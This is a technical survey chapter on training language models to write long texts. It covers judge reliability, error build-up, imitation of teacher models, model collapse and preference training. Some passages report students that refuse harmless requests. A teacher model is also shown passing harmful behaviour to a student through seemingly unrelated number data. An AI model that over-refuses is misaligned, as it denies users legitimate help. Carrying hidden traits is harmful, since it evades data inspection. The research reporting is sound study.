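### Planted contradictions

A judge that reads the whole text may miss flaws in it. Wu and colleagues tested this with the story of Snow White, in the same paper that compares the long-context datasets. They added a passage in which the queen smashes the magic mirror so that it can never speak again, but kept a later scene where the mirror answers her. They asked models from 2024 to name one significant logical flaw in the story. In a 3,089-word version, only OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found the contradiction, and not every time. In a 390-word version, the models nearly always found it.

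The test is informal, with one story and one planted flaw. The full fairy tale has other oddities that a model could name instead. Still, the models could see the problem in the short version, where the two scenes were close together.

Newer judges are much better at this task. Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in long stories, some 101,000 words away from the passage they contradicted. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the right category of error for 119. It also raised false alarms on 25% of the control texts, so such a judge's count of contradictions will include some that don't exist.

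Finding one planted contradiction is easier than listing every contradiction in a novel. When the same judge read whole stories by an earlier version of Wan and Chen's system, it reported about 40% fewer contradictions per 10,000 words in 50,000-word stories than in 20,000-word ones, and about 40% fewer again in 100,000-word stories. Wan and Chen concluded that the judge was listing a smaller share of the errors in longer stories, so they decided to count only the errors in the closing stretch.

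### How often judges agree with people

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected 1,966 texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and medical reviews. They ran eight judge configurations with and without aids such as a list of criteria or a reference answer. On average the judges matched human experts 56% of the time, and the best combination reached 67%, compared with 50% for guessing between two texts.

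The 56% figure slightly understates how well the judges agreed with the experts, because a judge counts as wrong if it refuses, runs out of space, or gives two reports the same score when the experts preferred one. GPT-4o mini scored 23% on the structure of surveys, well below chance, which suggests that such cases were common. On creative writing, where ties mattered less because the judges had to choose between two texts, agreement was still only 58%.

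Some judges' choices also depended on the order of the texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o mini picked the same position again, and therefore the other text, in 79% of pairs. Kimi-K2.6 did so in 11%.

Accuracy in judging texts fell as the texts got longer for one set of research reports, for surveys and for reasoning analyses, but not for creative writing, and there was no clear pattern for medical reviews. The kind of text seems to matter at least as much as its length.

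*Writing-RL* (2025) reports better agreement on long-form writing. Over 300 samples, four judges' agreement scores with human raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest and GPT-4o, the judge in LongBench-Write, scored lowest. The gap between these scores and the 56% probably reflects easier comparisons as well as different texts, and is a reason not to apply one study's agreement rate to another.

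### Judges that like length and their own style

Model judges tend to favor longer answers. This may be harmless for short answers, since a longer one often contains more, but in long texts it can reward padding. Chen and colleagues describe a question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation the user did not know. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and consisted mostly of general software instructions, with a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Because this is a chosen example, it doesn't show how common the error is.

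LongBench-Write's instruction to ignore length may reduce a judge's preference for longer texts, but it can't make the judge notice that a later section repeats an earlier one. A padded text can also gain points for breadth because it looks broad.

A second bias can arise when the judge also wrote the training data, as GPT-4o did for LongWriter-6k. A student trained on GPT-4o's prose picks up its phrasing and layout, and a judge biased toward its own style will score the student too high. Wan and Chen acknowledge a milder form of this problem, because their judge comes from the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna still scored higher on quality at 10,000 words, so any favoritism was too small to change the ranking.

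GPT-4o's bias toward its own prose does not seem to have determined the *LongWriter* results either. If the bias were strong, GPT-4o should have scored Quan and colleagues' Self-Lengthen student models clearly below those trained on its own texts, and it did not.

### Longer, but as good?

Developers often report that their models write longer with no loss of quality. GPT-4o's quality scores for LongWriter-9B rose when Bai and colleagues added long examples to its training data. These scores are some evidence that the texts are readable and on topic, but much weaker evidence that they avoid contradictions and restatement. A judge reading 8,000 words at once is most likely to miss those failures, and longer texts have more room for them.

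Judging output on the skyscraper-style tasks depends less on taste because the requests specify exactly what each section must include. Wu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and LongWriter-8B, which share a base model, on tasks that call for about 16,000 tokens.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | LongWriter-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sections written, out of those requested | 93.5% | 46.0% |
| Special instructions followed, in sections the model wrote | 23.4% | 32.6% |
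| Special instructions followed, out of all of them | 22.0% | 14.2% |
| Average length of successful attempts (words) | 8,804 | 11,036 |
| Combined score (first row times third) | 20.6% | 6.5% |

LongWriter-8B wrote more words than the model it was compared with and followed instructions better where it reached them, but it left out more than half of the sections. One likely reason is that its training texts were made up of pieces of 200 to 1,000 words. Describing a 100-floor building at 300 words a floor would take 30,000 words, more than the model wrote in any of Bai and colleagues' tests. The two models also had different chat training, so the long training examples may not explain the whole gap.

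A model can learn to write longer texts and lose the ability to finish a long list of tasks, and a quality score for essays would not reveal that loss. This doesn't mean that LongWriter-8B writes worse essays than Llama-3.1-8B. A claim of no loss would be more convincing with separate scores for the beginning and end of each text, a count of contradictions over a fixed number of words, and ratings from people who read the whole text without a model's summary.

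## Errors and habits passed from teacher to student

A teacher's text can contain false statements, and a student trains on them as if they were true. A long text is almost certain to contain some errors. If each sentence is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ sentences are all right is $0.99^n$, which is 90% for 10 sentences but only 5% for 300. At 20 words per sentence, 300 sentences are 6,000 words, slightly more than the average LongWriter-6k response. Each sentence in a text of that length would need to be right with probability 99.77% for the text to have an even chance of containing no errors.

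The share of wrong sentences stays at 1% whatever the length, but a longer text is more likely to contain at least one. A filter that accepts only error-free texts would keep about nine in ten of the 10-sentence texts and one in twenty of the 300-sentence ones. Without this filter, 6,000 of the long texts would contain about 18,000 wrong sentences. For long examples it makes more sense to check single claims than whole texts.

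The calculation assumes that every sentence carries the same risk. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this, arguing that errors fall mostly on a few "key" tokens that depend on distant parts of the text. If a text of $n$ tokens has $k$ key tokens, the chance that all of it is right is about

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), puts the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%. Take a text of 10,000 tokens and an error rate of 0.001. If the rate applies to every token, the text has almost no chance of being error-free. If it applies only to 500 key tokens and the others are never wrong, the chance is 61%.

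The chance depends on how $k$, the number of key tokens, grows with length. In a text four times as long, it falls to 37% if $k$ doubles and to 14% if $k$ quadruples. If key tokens remain a fixed 5% to 10% of the text, the chance still decays exponentially, but more slowly. The optimistic conclusion therefore requires key tokens to become rarer as a text gets longer, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* assumes.

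### Accuracy by length and position

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They changed only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Their program split each response into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. In the biographies, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. In the descriptions it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The error rate therefore rose by more than 60% in both cases. (The program disagreed with human checkers on about 11% of facts, but its mistakes probably affect short and long responses alike.)

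Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was that early errors lead to later ones. They made the first sentence of each biography false, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Later sentences were 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. Another was that accuracy is harder to maintain after a long stretch of text. The accuracy of a 200-word section on a person's career was almost the same whether 100 or 400 words came before it.

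The only cause the evidence supported was that GPT-4o ran out of well-known facts. When it wrote 400 words on one topic, such as early life, its factual accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points lower than when it split the 400 words between two topics. In one example, a 100-word biography said an Indian judge's term as chief justice began in 2010. A 200-word version added a sentence that wrongly dated the promotion to 2009.

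If this explanation is right, asking for more words on the same subject produces worse training data, while asking for a broader subject may not. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and 500 words is about a tenth of an average LongWriter-6k response, so the size of the effect at 5,000 words is unknown.

Summaries allow a stricter test because their facts can be checked against the source document. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in up to 30% of the original length. They divided each summary into five equal parts and used a second model to score how well the source supported each fact, from 0 to 1. Three of the models became less faithful toward the end, especially in long summaries, while Mistral-7B showed no consistent drop. In human summaries of news articles, faithfulness dipped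 in the middle and recovered, so the decline toward the end isn't a natural feature of summaries.

They also tried several remedies on documents of 7,000 tokens. Two of them bear directly on long-output training.

| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single call | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| LongWriter-8B, single call | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
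| Llama-3.1-8B, separate summaries of each chunk, then merged | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

LongWriter-8B started out more faithful than the ordinary model, but its faithfulness still declined, so training on long examples didn't remove the problem. Summarizing the document in chunks nearly removed the decline. This result favors chained generation for training data based on source documents, as long as each call receives only the part of the source it needs.

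In other measurements, errors were not most common at the end. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims toward the end of answers, though it had too few answers with more than a dozen claims to support a firm conclusion about those. In *Lost in Stories*, the average contradiction came between 12% and 49% of the way through a story, depending on its type. The true averages may be later, because a judge reading a whole story may miss more of the late errors.

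### Where errors stop being independent

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that one error causes another, but they changed only one sentence, usually by altering a date that the rest of the biography doesn't depend on. Results differ when many earlier statements are wrong. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks with long answers that a program can check item by item, such as multiplying large matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA sequence (swapping A with T and C with G).

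Models were more accurate early in an answer than late. An item was usually right when all the items before it were right, but only about half the time when 15% of them were wrong. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, or whether hard problems simply cause errors throughout, Amit and colleagues edited the earlier items in the DNA task and had the model write the next one again. Making correct items wrong lowered the model's accuracy, and correcting wrong items raised it by a smaller amount. The overall share of errors so far mattered about twice as much as errors in the last ten items.

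This is surprising because the letters of a DNA sequence don't depend on each other, so a wrong G gives no reason to get the next letter wrong. The model seems to match the accuracy of the text before it, much as it matches a style. Length separately lowered accuracy, but nearly all of that loss came within the first 67 items.

For many models, looking for items the model gave a low probability was little better than guessing at finding the errors within an answer. It worked better on whole lines. Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their probabilities a poorer guide to which parts were wrong.

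*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for errors that feed on each other. Suppose that a step fails with probability $\bar q$ when everything before it is right, and that each earlier failure raises this probability by an amount set by $c$. The probability of failure at step $t$ is then about

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.05$, the probability of failure is 2.5% at step 20 and 11% at step 50. The expected number of failures over 50 steps is about 2.1, compared with 0.5 if failures were independent. The formula isn't fitted to data and works only while the probabilities stay well below 1, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't predict how a given model will behave.

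Chained generation can easily bring this mechanism into training data, because each call treats the earlier pieces as given. For example, if the third piece of a history of Rome gives 17 BC instead of 27 BC as the year Augustus became emperor, the eighth may use that date and give him a reign of 30 years instead of 40. A check for contradictions would find nothing wrong, because the two pieces agree. A running summary or structured record would also carry the false date forward. *SuperWriter*'s checker and NSTAgent's record can keep a text consistent, but they don't ensure that it is accurate.

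Models also build on their own mistakes in conversations. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of false claims over several turns, measures how many of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappear in its later ones.

### Copying style without ability

Early attempts to train on a stronger model's outputs showed that a student picks up the teacher's style more easily than its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on tests of factual questions, general knowledge and programming, however much ChatGPT text they trained on.

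In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explained how two machine-learning methods differ, each with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the imitator's was entirely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant knowledge had little chance of noticing. Model judges may miss such errors too, since GPT-4's ratings followed the same trend as the crowd workers'.

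Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers like those in the factual test, the student came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Shen and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with coding agents. A student trained on 8,000 records of its teacher working on a single codebase matched the teacher on that codebase, while twice as many general records were not enough. They found that students could slightly exceed their teachers, but they expect such gains to stay modest.

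Studies of reasoning traces disagree about whether students learn the teacher's way of working. *ReJump* (2025) found that students trained on such traces explored, checked and overthought more than their base models. A student could therefore score below its base model on ordinary mathematics problems but above it on a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people need for the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and averaged 0.34 for models trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Those models' reasoning was also structured differently from R1's.

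Both findings can be true if students learn the teacher's visible habits, such as rechecking a result, without learning which problems need them. The equivalent in long writing would be a student that adds headings, background and a conclusion to every text, even when the request doesn't call for them. *SuperWriter*'s student, which wrote too much for short tasks, may be an example.

### Facts the student doesn't know

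A true statement can be a bad training target if the student has never learned the fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions and a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They asked the base model each question many times, varying the examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

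The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Over all the datasets and training lengths, this equation fitted its accuracy on new questions well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. For a dataset with equal numbers of each, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6% if the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% if it has learned everything.

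The damage extended to facts the model used to get right every time. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of questions about those facts correctly if training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

Later studies refine the picture:

- Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people with four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When one attribute consisted entirely of unknown facts, the model's accuracy on it more than halved, and it also did worse on real-world questions. A small set of facts that were all unknown did more damage than the same number mixed with known ones. Adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of it.
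- *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets the effect as forgetting, in which new facts disturb the ones the model already had.
- *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found the same effect in long answers, and for single claims within ordinary instruction data.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports the most relevant result for long writing, which is that models trained on model-written texts gave more factual long answers than models trained on reference texts. Filtering the claims in the training texts by the model's own internal estimate of whether they were true improved factuality further, to 12 to 30 percentage points above training on the reference texts alone.

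GPT-4o can produce many facts that a nine-billion-parameter student can't, and a 5,000-word history can contain hundreds of them. The student may learn from such a text that a good answer includes precise dates and names, and invent them when it doesn't know them. Bai and colleagues trained for only four epochs, which is within the safe range in the PaLM 2 experiments, but those experiments used answers of a few words and their results may not apply to long texts. Self-Lengthen has an advantage here because its training texts come from the student's own base model.

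### Reasoning traces that end in a wrong answer

Errors in the training data don't always do harm. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems and separated the reasoning traces that reached the right answer from those that didn't. They fine-tuned the base model Olmo3-7B for 16 passes over 400 traces of one kind or the other, then tested it on two sets of competition mathematics (AIME) and one of graduate-level science (GPQA).

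| Test | Accuracy after wrong-answer traces | Accuracy after right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 37.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| GPQA | 29.3% | 23.4% |

Training on wrong answers did no harm. It probably didn't help much either, since each AIME set has only 30 problems and the GPQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong traces came from harder problems, which may have made the traces more instructive.

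Another part of the explanation may be that the students were mainly learning to finish their answers. In the same team's experiments with a larger, more general dataset, Olmo3-7B reached a final answer in 24% of attempts after one pass over 51,200 examples, but in 89% after 32 passes over a smaller set. A trace with a wrong answer is as good an example of working through a long problem and then stopping as a trace with a right answer.

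Teacher quality still mattered. Kopiczko and colleagues compared traces from Qwen3-8B with those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives the student's best average accuracy over the three tests for two amounts of training.

| Teacher | 6,400 training steps | 25,600 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.1% | 35.5% |

With little training, the weaker teacher's student was not far behind the stronger teacher's. More training and more data greatly improved the stronger teacher's student but did not help the weaker teacher's. Kopiczko and colleagues compare this with earlier research by Burns and colleagues, in which students could at first outperform their weaker teachers but got worse with longer training.

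Errors in training data for coding agents also seem to do little harm. Shen and colleagues checked some records only loosely, by comparing the lines of two attempts at the same change, and found that these trained a student as well as records that reproduced the change in full. They argue that a record is valuable for the skills it shows, such as navigating a codebase, even when the final change is imperfect. The command-line experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on this question.

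There are several reasons to doubt that this tolerance extends to prose:

- **Where the error sits.** A trace with a wrong answer may consist of hundreds of sound steps and one slip. In an essay, the false statement is part of what the student is meant to produce.
- **Which examples go wrong.** Difficult mathematics problems give a student useful practice. The essays with the most errors are probably about obscure subjects, which are also the ones with the most facts the student doesn't know.
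- **What comes afterward.** A program can check a mathematical answer, so later training can penalize a student that has learned a bad method. A 6,000-word essay has no answer key.
- **What the tests measure.** AIME counts only the final answer. A student could have learned to include more false steps without losing a point.

The factuality experiments support this doubt, because the choice of claims in the training text clearly changed how factual the student's long answers were. No one has yet run the equivalent of the wrong-trace experiment for prose, which would train one student on long texts with errors and another on the same texts with the errors corrected.

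### Less visible habits

Some inherited habits are invisible in any single example. Li and Liu, who fine-tuned a model on synthetic financial writing, found that it inserted the same stock figures into summaries of unrelated documents. Amounts such as "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in up to half of the outputs. The original model invented sums of money in only 5.4% of its summaries. The version whose training also included financial questions and calculation, which one might expect to make a model more careful with numbers, did so in 90.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 98%.)

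When the source document contained no sums of money, the original model invented one in 0.8% of cases, while the fine-tuned models did so in at least 90%. These models had apparently learned that financial summaries contain large dollar amounts, but not that the amounts have to come from the document.

A student can also inherit its teacher's lack of variety. If a teacher names the heroine Elara in 30% of its fantasy stories, a student that matches the teacher's probabilities perfectly will too. Each story may be good, so a filter that scores texts one at a time won't catch the pattern. A developer has to count names, openings and section headings across the whole dataset, and can then remove some of the repeats or add texts by other models and by people.

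Refusals can also carry over from a dataset that contains them, as LongWriter-6k does. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found a less direct effect in students trained on a stronger model's reasoning. They often refused harmless requests in a test of ethical judgment, but declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, where declining would usually have been right. They also produced more stereotypes than ordinary chat models, though they leaked less private information. The paper compared the students with other models, not with their teachers, so it doesn't establish how much of this behavior they inherited and how much came from the change in training.

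Traits can even pass through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The student named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favorite animal, compared with about 12% before training. A teacher they had fine-tuned on insecure code passed on harmful behavior in the same way, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

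The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, or nearly the same one, and mostly vanished when they didn't. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from identical parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. The numbers had no such effect when the student only read them in its prompt, which suggests that they contain no hidden message that another reader could decode.

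This route probably contributed little to LongWriter-9B, because GPT-4o and GLM-4-9B don't share a base model. It matters more to a company that uses one of its models to write training data for another with the same base. Inspecting or filtering the texts may not remove an unwanted trait, so the company would have to test the teacher itself for it.

### Training on model output over many generations

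Developers may train each new student on the previous student's texts. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk as model collapse, in which models gradually lose skills as they train on their own outputs over generations.

Sampling alone can cause such losses. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in one out of every 10,000 of a model's texts. A dataset of 6,000 texts then has a 55% chance of not containing it at all. If it is missing, the next model has no example to learn from and will probably use the phrase even more rarely. Rare words, unusual plots and minority opinions disappear first, and common patterns make up a larger share of the text.

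In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. Each generation predicted real text less well than the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Keeping 10% of the original data in every round made the decline much smaller.

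Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding the new synthetic data to everything collected before. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate the error after $n$ generations, relative to a model trained on real data alone:

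$$\text{replacing: } n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: at most } \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if the data are replaced, but at most about 1.55 times if they accumulate. Experiments with small language models and image generators found the same contrast. However, Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

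Most long-output training involves only one generation, from a teacher such as GPT-4o to a student, so collapse in this sense isn't yet the main concern. Self-Lengthen runs for three rounds, but Quan and colleagues then train the original model on texts from all of them, which should limit how far the losses build up. Longer chains are harder to protect because the remedy is real data, and developers lack long human responses to real requests. Developers may also be in such a chain without knowing it, because the recent web pages they collect as human prose for instruction backtranslation will include some that a model wrote.

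## Ways to exceed the teacher: correction, preference training and rewards

A student that only imitates its teacher picks up the teacher's errors and habits, and at best writes about as well as the teacher. Developers can correct the teacher's texts before training, or have the teacher and student write the training texts together. They can also train the student on judgments of its own texts, so that it has no teacher's text to copy.

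### Sending faults back for rewriting

Chen and colleagues built their audit of long-input data into LongForge, a pipeline that generates such data. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads a document, writes five questions about it and answers each one. The audit checks whether each answer fully addresses its question and whether each reasoning step follows from the document or from earlier sentences. If an answer fails, the model gets it back with up to six specific complaints, each naming a missing piece of information or an unsupported claim. The model has three chances to write a better answer.

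| Attempt | Answers that passed | Running total, out of 20,480 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 17,912 | 87.5% |
| First rewrite | 1,943 | 97.0% |
| Second rewrite | 346 | 98.6% |
| Third rewrite | 117 | 99.2% |

Only 55.5% of the examples in the seven existing datasets pass the same test.

The test is lenient, though. An answer with six or more reasoning steps passes if 75% of them are supported, and 94% of the accepted answers have that many steps. In the single-question training set that Chen and colleagues drew from the accepted answers, about 7% of steps were still unsupported. Each answer also gets up to four tries at passing, and the checker, which is the same model that writes the answers, sometimes makes mistakes. Rewritten answers make up only 12% of the accepted ones, and the reported experiments don't compare students trained with and without them, so the loop's benefit to a student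 is unmeasured.

Each accepted pair took about 137 model calls, 99% of them for checking. The answers in that training set averaged 522 tokens. A 5,000-word response is about 7,700 tokens, or 15 times as long, and we can estimate how much checking it would need by scaling the calls that depend on answer length.

| Kind of call | Calls per question in LongForge | Estimate for a 5,000-word answer |
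|---|---|---|
| Writing questions and answers | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Searching each chunk of the document for evidence | 104 | 104 |
| Assembling the graph of reasoning steps | 5 | 5 or more |
| Judging the steps | 25 | about 370 |
| Total | about 136 | about 480 |

For 6,000 responses, that comes to 2.9 million calls. Each search would also be longer, because it presumably has to include the whole answer. At the DeepSeek-V4-Flash prices that Wan and Chen list, the searches would cost about 18 cents per response, compared with half a cent for writing it. The total for the dataset would be roughly $1,100, which is affordable, and it would rise in proportion to the length of the source document.

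Rewriting is the harder problem. A 5,000-word answer might have 300 reasoning steps, of which about 20 would be unsupported at LongForge's rate, and the model receives only six criticisms at a time. Rewriting the whole text can add new errors, so it would make more sense to rewrite the faulty passages and recheck only those. The 75% rule would also have to change, since it would accept a text with 75 unsupported steps out of 300. The loop also needs a source document, so it could check a report based on supplied papers but not a novel.

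### Texts that teacher and student write together

Correcting the teacher's errors leaves its style in place, and Huang and colleagues found that the style alone can do harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, already a finished reasoning model, on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions to programming problems, and it got worse. They blame the phrases that connect one idea to the next, such as "wait" and "let's see". In their account, training the student to use these phrases in the teacher's manner interfered with what it had already learned.

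TESSY has the student and teacher take turns writing a single response. The student starts, usually with a connecting phrase such as "Okay, let's see". After at most 20 tokens, a small classifier finds where that phrase ends and deletes anything beyond it. The teacher then writes the next piece of problem-solving, which a second classifier cuts in the same way, and the models alternate until the reasoning is complete. The student writes the final answer alone. Up to 78% of the tokens come from the teacher.

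| Training data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Teacher writes everything | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Student writes five answers, teacher picks one | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| TESSY | 36.7% | 25.4% |

Teacher-only data seems to harm only models that have already been extensively fine-tuned. When Huang and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, the teacher's data helped, but the result was still worse than the finished model.

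No one has tried this on long prose, where it would probably work less well. Phrasing is a large part of an essay's quality, so a classifier would struggle to separate "style" from "substance". The method may also make responses too short. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, TESSY's responses solved 11 percentage points more of OJBench than those of the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, but the teacher did slightly better when the limit was 64,000. Huang and colleagues suggest that the student's tendency to reason briefly led the teacher to finish sooner. That helps when a teacher rambles, but in long-output data it would pull responses back towards the length the student can already write, especially since the student writes the final answer.

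### Preference training on long texts

Preference training compares a better response with a worse one, and the student model can write both. In that case, the target is the best text the student can already write, as chosen by a judge, and repeated training can make such text more common.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P_{\text{student}}(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_{\text{student}}(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

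where $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, $P_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ a constant. At the start the student equals the frozen copy, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that training raises the log-probability of the better response by 5 and lowers that of the worse one by 5. The loss falls to 0.31.

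This signal is weaker per token in a long response. If the log-probability of an 8,000-token response increases by 5, each token becomes only about 0.06% more probable on average. The loss also treats the response as one unit, so it doesn't identify which parts were good, such as a particular chapter.

DPO helped the *LongWriter* models of 2024. It raised LongWriter-9B's overall score on LongBench-Write from 80.5 to 84.0, with gains of four points on length and three on quality. Bai and colleagues also found that human raters slightly preferred the version trained with DPO, which won 58% of the time against the version without it and tied with GPT-4o.

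### LongDPO: preferences for each step

Ping and colleagues gained less from ordinary DPO. They generated four responses to each request, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score them, and paired the best with one of the other three, chosen at random. On the English half of LongBench-Write, average quality rose by half a point for a LongWriter model based on Llama and didn't change for one based on Qwen2.5-7B.

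Their alternative, LongDPO, compares short pieces of text. The model writes four candidates for the first piece, each up to 2,048 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scores them on seven principles, and the best one becomes the start of the text. The process repeats for each following piece, to a depth of four. Each level yields one pair, the best candidate and another chosen at random, and the student learns to prefer the better piece given the text before it.

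Two additions are meant to keep the chosen pieces good:

- The program stores factual statements from the accepted pieces in a shared memory. It rejects a candidate that contradicts the memory, even if that candidate has the highest score.
- If the best candidate still averages 2.5 or less out of 5, the 70-billion-parameter model writes critiques and the student's model rewrites the piece with up to three of them in view.

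Ping and colleagues collected preference pairs for 2,500 requests and mixed them with ordinary preference data. The scores below are for requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words. The last column comes from LongGenbench, where LongWriter-8B performed poorly on the skyscraper-style tasks.

| Model | Length score | Quality score | Sections written, out of those requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter, Llama-based | 80.8 | 79.2 | 46.0% |
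| With ordinary DPO | 81.1 | 80.9 | 65.0% |
| With LongDPO | 88.3 | 85.1 | 69.4% |
| LongWriter, Qwen-based | 58.7 | 78.1 | 98.9% |
| With ordinary DPO | 60.9 | 78.8 | 96.0% |
| With LongDPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 98.5% |

Preference training restored much of the Llama-based model's lost ability to finish a list of sections, though Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.5% without long-output training.

The step-by-step loss adds little. When Ping and colleagues trained the Llama-based model with ordinary DPO on the pairs that LongDPO had collected, it wrote 67.9% of the sections, compared with 69.4% with the step-by-step version. The critiques matter more. Without them, about two thirds of the quality gain disappeared for the Llama-based model and nearly all of it for the Qwen-based one. Critiques by the student's own model recovered only part of that gain. Much of the improvement therefore still came from a stronger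 model, which supplied advice instead of finished text.

Three human annotators preferred the LongDPO texts in 62% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, but they agreed with one another only 58% to 65% of the time. The benefit of the shared memory is less clear. It raised the Qwen-based model's average on a set of fact-checking tests from 72.9 to 73.7, but those tests measure whether a model can judge claims, not whether it writes true ones.

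### LongWriter-Zero: rewards instead of examples

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu and colleagues argue that supervised training has two built-in limits. Existing models write the training data, which caps quality at their level and narrows the range of styles. The training loss also scores one token at a time, so it gives no direct signal about properties of the whole text, such as coherence. Reinforcement learning avoids both limits in principle, because the model learns from scores for whole texts that it wrote itself.

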